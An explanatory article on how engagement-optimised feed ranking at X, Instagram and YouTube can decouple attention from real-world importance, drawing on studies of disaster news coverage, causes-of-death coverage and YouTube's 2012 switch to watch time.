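# How engagement-optimised ranking can decouple attention from real-world importance

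## How ranked feeds hand out attention, and what importance means

Engagement-optimised ranking orders posts, videos or news stories by how much engagement a computer model predicts each will get. Engagement here means recorded user actions: clicks, views, watch time, likes, comments and shares. Most large social media feeds and recommendation lists order their items mainly this way. These feeds carry news alongside jokes, holiday pictures and quarrels, so the ranking affects how many people hear about an epidemic, a court ruling or a famine. Critics doubt that the number of people who hear about an event bears any sensible relation to how much is at stake. The doubt is hard to settle, partly because people in the debate tend to confuse what users click on, what they want, what is good and what matters.

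Attention was scarce before ranked feeds existed. In a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length, the economist Herbert Simon wrote that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, much as rabbits consume a limited supply of lettuce. As a result, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and people have to decide how to allocate the little they have. Simon also noted that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, and he suggested that his friends include the cost of reading their newspaper when working out what it cost them.

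Every list therefore favours some posts over others, even if nobody designed it to. Instagram has said that by 2016, before it introduced its ranking algorithm, people missed 70 percent of the posts in their feeds. Arvind Narayanan (2023), in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites the figure as evidence that some ranking is a practical necessity even in a feed made up only of accounts the person follows. Narayanan also points out that newest-first is itself a simple algorithm. Which posts people missed depended largely on when the posts were published and when people opened the app.

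### From a pool of posts to a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of the code behind its default feed, For You. Narayanan finds that the similarities between platforms' systems far outweigh the differences.

When someone opens the app, the system first gathers a pool of candidate posts. A post outside this pool cannot appear in the feed, however high it would have scored. According to the documentation that X (2026) released with its code, the pool combines recent posts by accounts the person follows with posts from the rest of the platform that a search model selects using the person's past engagement. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, posts from blocked accounts, and posts containing muted words. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that in the version X made public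 in 2023, this stage gathered roughly 1,500 posts, about half of them from followed accounts.

Next, a model estimates how likely this person is to take each of a range of actions on each remaining post. X's documentation lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching a video and lingering on the post, as well as negative actions such as muting the author or reporting the post. Some systems also predict amounts, such as seconds of viewing. Narayanan describes the method as looking at what similar people did with similar posts. The predictions depend mostly on past behaviour. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Instagram's owner, Meta, reports that on Instagram's main feed, the prediction that someone will like a post has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often that person likes posts in general.

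These predictions are less accurate than the reputation of such systems suggests. According to Narayanan, people on most platforms engage with fewer than 1 percent of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok the share was only a little over 5 percent in 2023. The predictions are accurate in aggregate, so a system that is usually wrong about how one person will respond to one post can still be good at finding the posts that will do well with a million people.

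The system then combines the predictions for each post into a single number, the ranking score:

ranking score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × its predicted probability or amount)

The platform gives positive weights to actions it regards as good signs and negative weights to actions such as blocking or reporting. Suppose a video of a skateboarding dog has a 10 percent chance of a like from a given user and a 1 percent chance of a reply, while a notice about contaminated tap water has a 2 percent chance of each. With a weight of 1 for likes and 5 for replies, the dog video scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 and the water notice scores 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12, so the video ranks first. If the reply weight is 10 instead, the scores become 0.20 and 0.22, and the notice ranks first, although the water is no more contaminated than before.

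After scoring posts, X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, so that one prolific account does not fill the screen, and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the person does not follow. It then sorts the posts, keeps the top of the list, and runs a last check that removes deleted posts, spam and gore. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, an essay for the Integrity Institute, mentions hundreds of tweaks in a typical ranking function, many of them guesses at whether a post is spam, offensive or false. "Engagement-optimised" therefore describes the main component of a feed's ranking, and feeds fit the term to different degrees. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) makes the same reservation about modern feeds in general, but describes Twitter's as optimising predominantly for engagement.

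Finally, the system records what the person did and uses that record in later predictions, which creates a feedback loop. In a pilot study with 876 participants on a simulated feed, *Yourfeed* (2022) found that time per post fell over the session, from the most on the top post to the least on the bottom one. A highly placed post therefore collects more engagement partly because of its position, and engineers have to separate that effect from real interest. Small differences can also compound. Narayanan gives the example of a creator with two pieces of content, one 10 percent more engaging than the other, and says the more engaging one might get a hundred times the reach. To learn about posts without a track record, systems set aside some places in the feed for exploration, which gives up some immediate engagement.

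### Who sets the weights

A prediction is a forecast, and the logs will show whether it was a good one. The weights are different in kind. Li and Gao call the setting of weights "a judgment made by the platform", since no quantity of data can establish how many likes a reply is worth until somebody has said what the feed is for. X gave a reply a weight of 13.5 in the code of 2023 and 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026. Frequent adjustment of this sort is normal in the industry, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

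People still choose the metrics that guide ranking, even where engineers no longer pick these numbers by hand. Chen and colleagues report that at Instagram an automatic procedure tunes the numbers against a few "north-star" metrics, and live randomised experiments test each new term. They name sessions and daily active users as Meta's core measures of visits and retention. Cunningham, too, holds that platforms value engagement as a means to long-run retention, and would give up a good deal of engagement to get more retention.

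None of this puts importance into the score. The models learn from logged actions, which don't record how many people a matter affects. That information has to come from outside the log, from sources such as death counts, estimates of the number affected, and editors or other experts. Adding it to the formula would be easier than obtaining it. On Instagram, a new term is a configuration change that ships in hours, provided that there is a number to put in it. The platform would also have to choose the term's weight. If it tuned that weight against visits, as it does the others, importance would count only to the extent that it helped bring people back, which could be very little.

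### Exposure, engagement and attention

The logs used to rank feeds capture only part of people's attention. Exposure is an item's appearance on a person's screen, whether or not the person notices it. Engagement is what the person does in response that the platform can record. Attention is the time or notice the person gives the item. A person can read every word of a report on a bombing without tapping anything, or repost an article without opening it.

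Dwell time, the length of time a post stays visible, is a better measure of attention than likes, but an imperfect one. *Quantifying attention via dwell time and engagement* (2022) describes an experiment in which participants scrolled through 120 real posts and could like or share any of them, while software timed how long each post was in view. When two posts were fully visible at once, the researchers had to assume that the participant was looking at both. Most studies of real platforms have only counts of views or shares, or a list of what appeared on the screen, so their conclusions about attention deserve less confidence.

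### Four things a ranking could serve

A platform could rank items by engagement, the user's stated preference, quality, or importance to the public. These criteria often produce different rankings.

Stated preference is what people say they want to see when asked. It differs from engagement even in simple cases. Earlier research summarised in *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest* (2020) found that people may click on a news article they already think they dislike. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a larger comparison, in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their basic values and compared the For You feed with the feed of followed accounts. The For You feed was more likely to amplify posts at odds with a user's values than posts in line with them. However, values are not quite the same as a request for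 particular posts, and direct requests do not always please reformers. Cunningham reports that when platforms asked users about content the platforms considered sensitive, such as crude language or hyper-partisan politics, they were often disappointed to find that users felt fairly positive about it.

Quality is how well made or trustworthy an item is, including whether its claims survive a fact-check and whether its headline misleads. Cunningham argues that engagement is a poor guide to quality when defects are hidden, because a click or a like registers only an immediate reaction. Readers can tell immediately whether a joke is funny, but a factual claim can be much less true than it seems. Quality is also different from importance. A badly spelt flood warning may be the most important post of the day, while a careful, accurate recipe for plum cake has hardly any importance.

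Importance here means how much a matter affects people's lives, by a stated measure such as deaths, the number of people affected or expert judgement. Engagement and stated preference describe how one person relates to one item, whereas importance to the public does not depend on the viewer. The measure must be stated because different measures give different results. A heatwave may kill thousands, while a change to election law would have no importance if measured by deaths. Much research on news uses topic as a rougher substitute for importance. *The Divergent Online News Preferences of Journalists and Readers* gives the rationale that citizens need news about public affairs to deliberate and take part in politics. Topic is a poor guide in borderline cases, since a candidate's slip of the tongue counts as public affairs and a hurricane counts as weather.

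### When clicks follow importance

Engagement can track importance even when the ranking formula has no term for importance, because people sometimes seek out what matters. The best evidence comes from *The news gap*, in which Pablo Boczkowski and Eugenia Mitchelstein compared the stories that news sites displayed most prominently with the stories that readers clicked most. They drew on more than 50,000 stories from twenty sites in seven countries. Journalists favoured public affairs more than readers did, whatever the site's politics or the national media culture, but the gap narrowed during elections and government crises.

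A November 2013 article on Northwestern University's website describes a study of more than 23,000 stories from six sites. In the last two weeks of the 2008 American presidential campaign, the share of public-affairs news differed by only 8 percent between journalists' and readers' choices, but the difference grew more than fourfold afterwards. The LSE's 2014 book review of the work adds that readers' choices varied more over time than journalists' did. This evidence suggests that a ranking based on clicks would do fairly well in the two weeks before an election and much worse at ordinary times, when slow problems such as a failing pension system need attention. The study measured clicks on pages that editors had laid out, so it describes the reader preferences that an engagement-based ranking would work from, not the effect of such a ranking.

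### What decoupling is, and how to show that ranking causes it

Decoupling here means a weak or negative relation, across many items, between the attention they get and their importance. To establish it, a researcher needs a defined set of items, a measure of importance fixed in advance, a measure of attention, and the correlation between the two. A single example, such as a celebrity's haircut ranked above a massacre, can't show a relation across many items.

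The measured correlation between engagement and importance can depend on which posts a study includes. Cunningham describes this problem in studies of quality, and it applies equally to importance. Suppose that engagement and importance are unrelated across all available posts, and that the ranking rewards both. Users then see only posts that are engaging, important, or occasionally both, and among these the engaging ones are less important on average. A researcher who examined only what users saw would find a negative correlation and might blame engagement for it, even though the ranking was promoting important posts. Avoiding this error requires measuring all the posts that could have appeared, which outsiders can seldom do.

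A sound finding that attention is decoupled from importance still leaves the cause open. Most of the available posts may be trivial, or people may ignore important posts wherever they appear in the feed. To show that the ranking is responsible, researchers have to compare it with an alternative.

A ranked feed can be compared with a chronological one. In experiments during 2020, Meta gave some users a newest-first feed for three months. Among those on Facebook, the share of political news in the posts they saw rose by 40 percent, in Cunningham's summary, and time spent on Facebook fell by 20 percent. If exposures fell in step with time, those users saw only about 12 percent more political news in total. Comparing a ranked feed with editors' choices shows how far the ranking departs from professional judgement, but editors usually pick from a different pool and have habits of their own.

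The cleanest test is to randomly assign users to versions of the same feed that rank the same posts with different weights. Platforms run such experiments constantly, but to measure their own metrics. Narayanan stresses that these experiments rely on each user's behaviour being independent of everyone else's, a condition that fails for harms to society as a whole. A trial on a small fraction of users also won't show how publishers would respond if the new weights applied to everyone.

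### The case for ranking by engagement

The people who built these systems had good reasons to rank by engagement. Every post shown yields some evidence of what people value, without a questionnaire. YouTube researchers quoted by Narayanan explained in 2016 that they trained on completed views rather than ratings or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more of them. Without some ranking, much attention is wasted, as the 70 percent of Instagram posts that people missed suggests, and a random list would do no better. Other media have long published bestseller lists and box-office charts for the same reason. Behavioural ranking also finds small audiences that no editor would serve. Narayanan gives the example of a Princeton resident who wants to hear about new local restaurants, in a town too small to support an account devoted to them.

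Cunningham reports that in experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds typically show daily use 1 to 9 percent higher in the long run than users with chronological feeds, and spend at least 10 percent more time. The extra time proves little by itself, since a compulsive habit would produce the same result. Returning month after month is better evidence that people get something they value.

The argument is strongest when the viewer can judge an item on sight and is the only person affected by the choice. It weakens as more of the consequences fall on other people. For example, someone who scrolls past a report on a failing dam upstream of another town loses nothing by it, and the platform correctly logs that this user was not interested.

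## Before algorithms: disasters on American television and causes of death in the press

For most of the twentieth century, editors and producers decided which distant events the public heard about. Even then, attention followed importance only loosely, which weakens the case for blaming ranked feeds for much of today's mismatch. The best evidence comes from research on natural disasters and causes of death, because public bodies record death tolls in both fields independently of the press. Researchers can therefore compare those tolls, as a measure of importance, with the amount of news coverage.

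### Disasters on the evening news

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day, a fifteen-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The Columbine school massacre had happened a month earlier, and the American television networks covered the Atlanta shooting extensively but did not mention the storm. The US ambassador did not declare the storm a disaster, so its victims received no relief from the American government. About a year before, at a quieter time for news, a storm of similar size had killed 250 people in India. The networks covered that storm, the ambassador declared a disaster two days later, and relief followed.

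In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) tested whether this pair of storms was typical. They assembled data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries from 1968 to 2002. They measured importance by the number of people killed and the number affected (injured, homeless or in need of immediate help). To measure attention, they searched an archive of evening news on ABC, CBS, NBC and, from 1995, CNN. They counted a disaster as covered if any broadcast mentioned it between two days before it struck and forty days after. The networks covered around 10 percent of the disasters, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19 percent.

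When the death toll was ten times higher, the probabilities of coverage and relief each rose by about ten percentage points. A tenfold rise in the number of people affected also raised the probability of relief by about ten points, but that of coverage by only three. This suggests that television coverage tracked deaths more closely than the number of people affected.

### Separating the news from the disaster

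Disasters that made the news were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief than those that did not. Severe disasters attract both coverage and aid, and officials may alert reporters to disasters they already intend to help with, so this difference doesn't prove that coverage caused the relief. Controlling for the numbers killed and affected reduces the difference to between 13 and 16 points, but no database records everything that makes a disaster severe.

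Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked for something that changed the amount of coverage without changing the disasters. Economists call such a variable an instrument. An evening broadcast had a fixed length, half an hour on three of the networks, so a big story on one subject pushed out smaller stories on others. The first instrument was the Olympic Games, which don't affect how severe a disaster is but took up an average of 3.6 network news stories a day while they lasted.

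The second instrument, called news pressure, was the number of minutes a typical broadcast gave to its top three stories, averaged over the forty days after the disaster. The average was just under eight minutes. On the day of the verdict in O.J. Simpson's murder trial in 1995, the top three stories took sixteen and a half minutes, and NBC reported nothing else.

An extra 2.4 minutes on the top three stories lowered the probability that the networks covered a disaster by 4 percentage points, and the probability of US relief by 3 points. During the Olympics, coverage was about 5 points less likely and relief about 6 points less likely. A disaster during the Games needed three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

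Each extra minute of news pressure reduced the share of disasters covered by 1.63 percentage points and the share receiving relief by 1.19 points. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of coverage on relief, 0.73. So of every hundred disasters that lost news coverage to a competing story, about 73 also lost relief. In a fuller model that controls for severity, the figure is 68.

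This reading assumes that the instruments are unrelated to the severity of the disasters. After allowing for the seasons, which affect both storms and news, Eisensee and Strömberg found no significant relation between either instrument and the numbers killed or affected. The reading also assumes that competing news affects relief only by displacing coverage of disasters. This is harder to defend, since officials might have neglected a flood because they were following the Simpson trial themselves.

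Two checks make such distraction an unlikely explanation. The Olympic effect on relief was just as strong when the analysis excluded the politically charged summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984. Excluding the third of each year's disasters with the most competing news also left the estimated effect of coverage about the same, although the smaller sample made the estimate much less precise. This second check is relevant because officials may overlook a disaster in a busy week, but a lack of other news on television is unlikely to make them declare one.

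The figure of 68 points applies only to marginal disasters, those that the networks would cover only when little else was happening. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake was certain to receive relief with or without television, and many small landslides would have received none in either case. Eisensee and Strömberg conclude that, across all disasters, coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 points on average. The data support a real effect for marginal disasters, but its size is uncertain. The standard error of 25 points implies a 95 percent range from about 19 points to more than 100, which is impossible for a change in probability.

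A declaration in those years allowed the ambassador to spend only $25,000 immediately, but the total relief at stake was larger. In 2002, other US agencies added an average of four dollars for every dollar the disaster office spent. The study doesn't establish why coverage mattered. Viewers may have lobbied their representatives, politicians may have wanted credit for a visible rescue, or officials may have taken a news report as a sign that the public cared.

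### Volcanoes, droughts and famines

A disaster's chance of coverage depended heavily on its type. The table gives Eisensee and Strömberg's figures for seven of the eleven types they studied. The last column shows how many people would have to die in each type of disaster, for every death in a volcanic eruption, to get the same chance of coverage, other things being equal.

| Type of disaster | Average number killed | Average number affected | Share covered | Deaths needed per volcano death |
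|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 853 | 39,008 | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 1,522 | 173,015 | 33% | 2 |
| Storm | 646 | 601,490 | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 170 | 1,724,851 | 9% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 249 | 27,528 | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 18,657 | 5,740,623 | 4% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 4,293 | 734,630 | 3% | 38,920 |

In the study's detailed results, one volcano death brought the same chance of coverage as nearly 40,000 deaths from food shortages or about 2,400 from drought. The study's best-known claim, which comes from its introduction, gives the drought figure as 40,000.

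The figure is uncertain even for food shortages. The chance of coverage in the model is 64 percentage points higher for an eruption than for a food shortage with the same death toll. In this version of the model, each doubling of deaths adds only about 4 points, so closing the gap takes about fifteen doublings, which multiply the toll by almost 40,000. A food shortage would have to kill about 389,000 people to match an eruption that killed ten, more than the 300,000 killed by the deadliest disaster in the data. The data include only 38 food shortages, and the networks covered 3 percent of them, or about one. Changing the estimate for food shortages by one standard error would multiply or divide the ratio by about five.

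The raw percentages are more reliable. Droughts killed over twenty times as many people per disaster as volcanoes did, but the networks covered 4 percent of droughts and 30 percent of eruptions. Part of that gap may come from the method, since a drought has no clear first day and much of its coverage could fall outside a six-week window. But this can't explain why the networks covered earthquakes at more than twice the rate of storms, since both strike on a known date. Andrew Natsios, an administrator of the US aid agency, said that in slow disasters "there are fewer spectacular events to report on".

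Eisensee and Strömberg also estimate that, after allowing for type and severity, a disaster in Africa needed 45 times as many deaths as one in Europe to have the same chance of coverage. This ratio comes from the same kind of calculation as the one for volcanoes, so its exact size deserves the same caution.

News outlets in other countries showed similar preferences. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, analysed 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. For each of 3,769 disasters, they measured how much more often foreign outlets mentioned the stricken country in the following three days. Mentions rose by 7.4 percent after an earthquake, 2.1 percent after a wildfire and 1.3 percent after a storm. Floods, droughts and extreme temperatures produced no consistent rise. The order was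 broadly the same across the reporting countries. Three days is far too short to judge the coverage of a drought, but that objection is weaker for floods.

Deaths predicted coverage in this study too, and coverage rose markedly once a disaster had killed more than about twenty people. The relation was stronger between countries with closer social ties. Fetzer and Garg's model predicts that German outlets would react about as much to a storm that killed 100 people in Bangladesh as to one that killed 43 in Italy. Indian outlets would react as much to 45 deaths in Bangladesh as to 100 in Italy. Some of this difference is defensible, since readers have relatives and business in some countries and not in others. But a death toll is a measure of importance that doesn't depend on who is reading, and for the same toll, attention depended heavily on where people died.

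### Causes of death in the press

Disasters are rare and sudden, so they may be an unfair test of how the news covers ordinary risks. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), by Hannah Ritchie, Tuna Acisu and Edouard Mathieu, compares American deaths in 2023 with that year's articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the website of Fox News. It covers the twelve biggest causes of death, plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism. These fifteen causes accounted for 76 percent of all deaths.

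Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of the deaths from these fifteen causes and received 7 percent of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage, although homicide caused less than 1 percent of the deaths and terrorism killed sixteen people. The three outlets differ in their politics but divided their coverage in much the same way. A check of more than 200 American news sources gave similar results.

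To express the mismatch for a single cause, the researchers compare two shares:

share of deaths = deaths from the cause ÷ deaths from all fifteen causes

share of coverage = articles about the cause ÷ articles about all fifteen causes

According to the data that Our World in Data released with the article, heart disease killed 680,981 people, or 29.5 percent of the total. The *New York Times* published 436 articles about it, or 2.8 percent of the paper's total, so its share of coverage was roughly a tenth of its share of deaths. Homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths.

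The ratio for terrorism is above 18,000, but it is less informative than it looks. It is based on sixteen deaths, so another sixteen would halve it even if news coverage stayed the same. It also compares American deaths with articles that include reports about terrorism in conflicts abroad (Acisu, 2025, methods note to *Does the news reflect what we die from?*).

The searches were fairly crude. An article counted if it used words related to a cause more than once, which excluded many obituaries and other passing mentions. The list of words for homicide includes "shooting", "execution" and "killing", so some war reporting probably counted as homicide. Correcting such errors would reduce the share of coverage given to violent death, but only an enormous correction would bring it near 1 percent.

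A count from 2023 can't serve as a pre-algorithm baseline, because newspapers had by then been publishing to ranked feeds for years. Older data show the same pattern. *It Takes Two to Tango*, a paper on health news in Israel, summarises a study by Bomlitz and Brezis of how American media covered six health hazards in 2003, before Facebook existed. SARS and bioterrorism together killed fewer than a dozen people but generated more than 100,000 reports, far more than smoking and physical inactivity, which caused over a million deaths.

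In *Death in the news*, Isch tracked how major US newspapers covered fourteen risks from 1999 to 2020. Heart disease killed 323 people for every article about it, and homicide killed about three. Isch also found that a risk got only slightly more coverage in periods when it killed more people. Changes in deaths accounted for about 2 percent of the changes in coverage.

Such coverage may affect what people fear. Our World in Data cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 33 percent of Americans who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their families, compared with 10 percent of those who rarely or never did. Frightened people may seek out crime news, so the comparison can't show whether the news or the fear came first. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than a year earlier, although crime fell a great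 deal over that period.

### What death counts leave out

Nobody involved in these comparisons thinks that coverage should match deaths exactly. Owen (2019), in Nieman Lab, cites the journalist and programmer Dan Nguyen, who argued that expecting a match is unreasonable and that many readers might not want one. Deaths are an attractive measure because they are countable and hard to dispute, but they leave out several things that a sensible editor would consider.

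Novelty is one of them. Almost 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, but readers would learn nothing new if a newspaper reported this every morning. A subject can be important even when another article about it adds little. This is a good reason to give a cause of death less coverage than its death toll would suggest, but it doesn't fully explain the pattern, because a rise or fall in deaths is itself news, and by Isch's estimate newspaper coverage scarcely responded to such changes.

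Death counts also include only the harm that happened, and attention may have helped prevent more. Ritchie (2019), in an earlier article also called *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, gives the example of people who read about cancer symptoms and see a doctor in time. Heavy coverage of SARS in 2003 could likewise have been reasonable even though few Americans died, because nobody knew how far the new disease would spread. A better measure would be the number of deaths that could still be prevented, but that is much harder to count.

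*Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (2020) counts the preventable causes behind deaths, such as tobacco and poor diet, instead of the diseases on death certificates. The correlation between these causes' rankings by deaths and by media mentions was practically zero (−0.02), a clear case of decoupling. Tobacco caused nearly 16 percent of American deaths in 2017 but got the fewest mentions of any cause. Firearms got more mentions than tobacco, toxic agents and microbes combined. Poor diet got the most mentions even though it is hardly a sensational subject, so sensationalism does not fully explain the coverage.

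A risk's importance to readers also depends on what they can do about it. They can stop smoking or have their blood pressure checked, but can do little about a terrorist attack, so the coverage looks worse by this standard than by deaths alone. Governments can act on both kinds of risk, but in a sample of 1,540 articles, Isch found that those on dramatic risks often discussed policies, whereas those on chronic illness concentrated on what individuals could do for themselves.

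These objections carry less weight for the disasters. A famine abroad may not be new on its fortieth day, but relief can still save lives, and Eisensee and Strömberg showed that coverage affected whether relief came. For subjects where deaths are a poor measure, such as elections or court rulings, researchers could use editors' ratings of importance or, more roughly, the share of a feed that comes from news outlets.

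### What gets published and what gets read

Attention is also hard to measure, because an article count shows how much newspapers publish, not how much people read. The 436 articles on heart disease may have had more readers than a larger number of crime reports, or almost none. The counts alone cannot distinguish a public that ignores heart disease from newspapers that seldom write about it.

A 2018 project by Owen Shen, a student at the University of California, San Diego, partly separates press coverage from public interest. Shen compared thirteen causes' shares of US deaths with their shares of coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* and of Google searches. In Ritchie's summary, cancer caused just under a third of the deaths and received 37 percent of the searches, but only 13 to 14 percent of the coverage. People were looking for information about cancer, so the shortfall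 was in what the newspapers published.

Heart disease, by contrast, caused about a third of the deaths but received only 2 to 3 percent of both searches and coverage. Suicide, homicide and terrorism together caused less than 3 percent of the deaths but made up more than two-thirds of the coverage, and their share of searches also exceeded their share of deaths. Overall, Ritchie judges that searches matched the actual causes of death much more closely than newspaper coverage did.

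In a 2025 article, Our World in Data places more of the responsibility on readers, arguing that people are much more likely to click on a story about a murder than one about kidney disease and that news organisations need the traffic. The article gives no click data for the causes of death it studied. Both accounts could be true, because people search and click in different situations. Someone with a worrying symptom types the name of a disease into Google, and the same person, with nothing particular in mind, may open a story about a murder because it is on the page. People mostly use feeds in the second situation, so their clicks there provide little information about what they would have looked up.

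Even within a feed, the results depend on which user action is recorded. For *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement* (2026), Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan built an imitation social network and used it to run one study in Britain and three in the United States. Each participant spent two minutes scrolling through 100 or 120 political posts, half from the left and half from the right, in random order. The site cut off every post after about 100 characters. The researchers counted a click on "Read more" as attention and a like or share as engagement.

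Participants' politics were only weakly related to which posts they opened. With each standard deviation further right in ideology, the odds of expanding a right-wing post rather than a left-wing one rose by about 8 percent, while the odds of liking or sharing it almost doubled. In a preprint of the same research, the association with ideology was described as about seven times as strong for engagement as for attention. The pooled estimates in the published version are 0.07 for attention and 0.63 for engagement, in log-odds, which gives a ratio of nine. These ratios are unstable because the attention estimate is so close to zero, but the gap appeared in all four studies.

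The participants came from online panels and saw only political content, and political slant may be more obvious on a real platform, where names and pictures reveal it. Clicking "Read more" is also engagement in the wider sense, because a platform can log the click. The experiment therefore compares a private action with public ones, and people seem to be more partisan in what they endorse than in what they read.

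In its experiment with timed scrolling, *Quantifying attention via dwell time and engagement* found that people spent longer on sensational posts than on credible ones, but favoured credible posts when deciding what to like or share. Neither experiment measured importance, but their results suggest that ranking by likes would sort people by party more than ranking by expanded posts would, and that ranking by viewing time could favour sensational posts over credible ones.

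## YouTube's change from counting views to counting watch time

In 2012 YouTube switched from ranking videos mainly by expected clicks to ranking them by expected watch time. Its engineers have since published their reasons and much of their method, which makes the change an unusually well-documented example of how the choice of metric affects which videos rank highest. Most of the evidence about the change's effects also comes from the company.

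### What ranking by views rewarded

When Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the team put views above everything else and used machine learning to maximise clicks, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Views rose sharply, but people often moved from one video to the next without finishing any. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a picture of a punch, find a man in his living room talking about it, and try another video. The system counted each click as a success even when the video disappointed the viewer. In a 2012 blog post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube conceded that its old ranking had rewarded videos for attracting clicks rather than for keeping viewers, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example.

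On March 15, 2012, YouTube made watch time, the total time viewers spend on a video, the deciding factor in its recommendations. It extended the change to search results later that year. Daily views immediately fell by about 20 percent. Goodrow told Business Insider that as many people visited the site as before and that watch time rose significantly. Some creators lost much of their income, including one who had given up a job to make misleading videos and could no longer pay the mortgage. YouTube also had a commercial reason for the change, since longer viewing left more room for advertisements.

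It is less certain whether total viewing rose immediately. YouTube's 2012 post reported that it did, without giving a figure, but Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that total time on the site had fallen along with views. After a 20 percent drop in views, the average view has to be 25 percent longer to keep the total steady. Softpedia's figures show an increase of only 17 percent, from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95, which would leave the total about 7 percent lower. However, site-wide figures reflect everything else that happened that spring as well as the new ranking. YouTube could run a controlled comparison of the two rankings, but outsiders have to rely on its report of the result. Business Insider reported that watch time later grew by 50 percent a year.

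### Four invented videos

An invented example shows what the change could do to important videos. Suppose that YouTube has four videos to rank for the same group of people, with these results:

| Video | Click-through rate | Average time watched after a click | Watch time per exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: misleading thumbnail | 10% | 30 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| B: explainer on flood risk | 4% | 300 seconds | 12.0 seconds |
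| C: stunt | 8% | 480 seconds | 38.4 seconds |
| D: evacuation notice | 6% | 40 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

The last column is the click-through rate multiplied by the average time watched. Ranking by clicks gives the order A, C, D, B, with the misleading video first and the explainer last. Ranking by watch time per exposure gives C, B, A, D. The misleading video drops to third and the explainer rises to second, as YouTube intended. But the evacuation notice, the most important video of the four for anyone in the danger zone, drops from third to last.

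The notice does badly because it is short. If the whole message lasts 40 seconds, no viewer can add much more than 40 seconds of watch time, however useful the message is. The notice would need a click-through rate of 30 percent to match the explainer and 96 percent to match the stunt. *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023) analyses the general problem that watch time depends on a video's length as well as on the viewer's interest.

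In 2012 YouTube told creators that shorter videos would not do better just because viewers finished more of them. It was optimising for a video's contribution to the whole viewing session, including what the viewer watched next. This could favour a short comedy sketch that leads viewers to six more over an evacuation notice, which succeeds when people stop watching and leave the house.

### How the 2016 model estimated watch time

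To rank videos by watch time, the system has to estimate it before showing them. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a way to do this with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a person clicks. The paper's version weights each click by how long the person watched, so that its output approximates the expected watch time each time a video is shown.

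The training data consist of past occasions when YouTube showed someone a video. Those that led to a click are positive examples, and the rest are negative. Each positive example gets a weight equal to the time the person watched, and each negative example gets a weight of 1. A click followed by 300 seconds of viewing therefore counts as much in training as 300 clicks followed by one second each.

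Consider a set of N exposures that look identical to the model, of which k led to clicks. Let ΣT be the total time watched after those clicks. The model chooses a probability p to minimise the weighted prediction error:

error = −ΣT × log(p) − (N − k) × log(1 − p)

At the minimum, the ratio of p to 1 − p, known as the odds, equals the ratio of the two total weights:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p) = ΣT ÷ (N − k)

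The quantity that YouTube wanted was the expected watch time per exposure, ΣT ÷ N. The odds have the same numerator, but their denominator leaves out the exposures that led to clicks. Dividing the top and bottom by N, and writing P for the click-through rate k ÷ N, gives the relation between the two:

odds = expected watch time ÷ (1 − P) ≈ expected watch time × (1 + P)

When P is small, the odds are therefore close to the expected watch time. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022), which sets out the derivation, puts YouTube's click-through rate at around 0.01, so the odds would overestimate the expected watch time by about 1 percent. A logistic regression calculates the logarithm of the odds, so the system only has to take the exponential of that number to get its estimate in seconds.

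In 1,000 exposures, the invented explainer on flood risk (B) gets 40 clicks and 12,000 seconds of viewing. Dividing those seconds by the 960 exposures without a click gives odds of 12.5, compared with a true average of 12 seconds per exposure. The odds are 3.3 for the misleading video (A), 41.7 for the stunt (C) and 2.6 for the notice (D). The click-through rates in the example are well above 1 percent, so the errors are larger than YouTube's would have been, but the order is still C, B, A, D. The notice comes last because the model estimates watch time, so a more accurate estimate wouldn't raise its rank.

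The method also depends on people choosing which videos to click. *SWaT* (2024) points out that the approximation does not suit short-video apps, where every video starts automatically. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) notes that such feeds lack reliable click data to train on. The 2016 formula is best read as describing how YouTube once ranked videos that people had to select.

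### Surveys and several objectives at once

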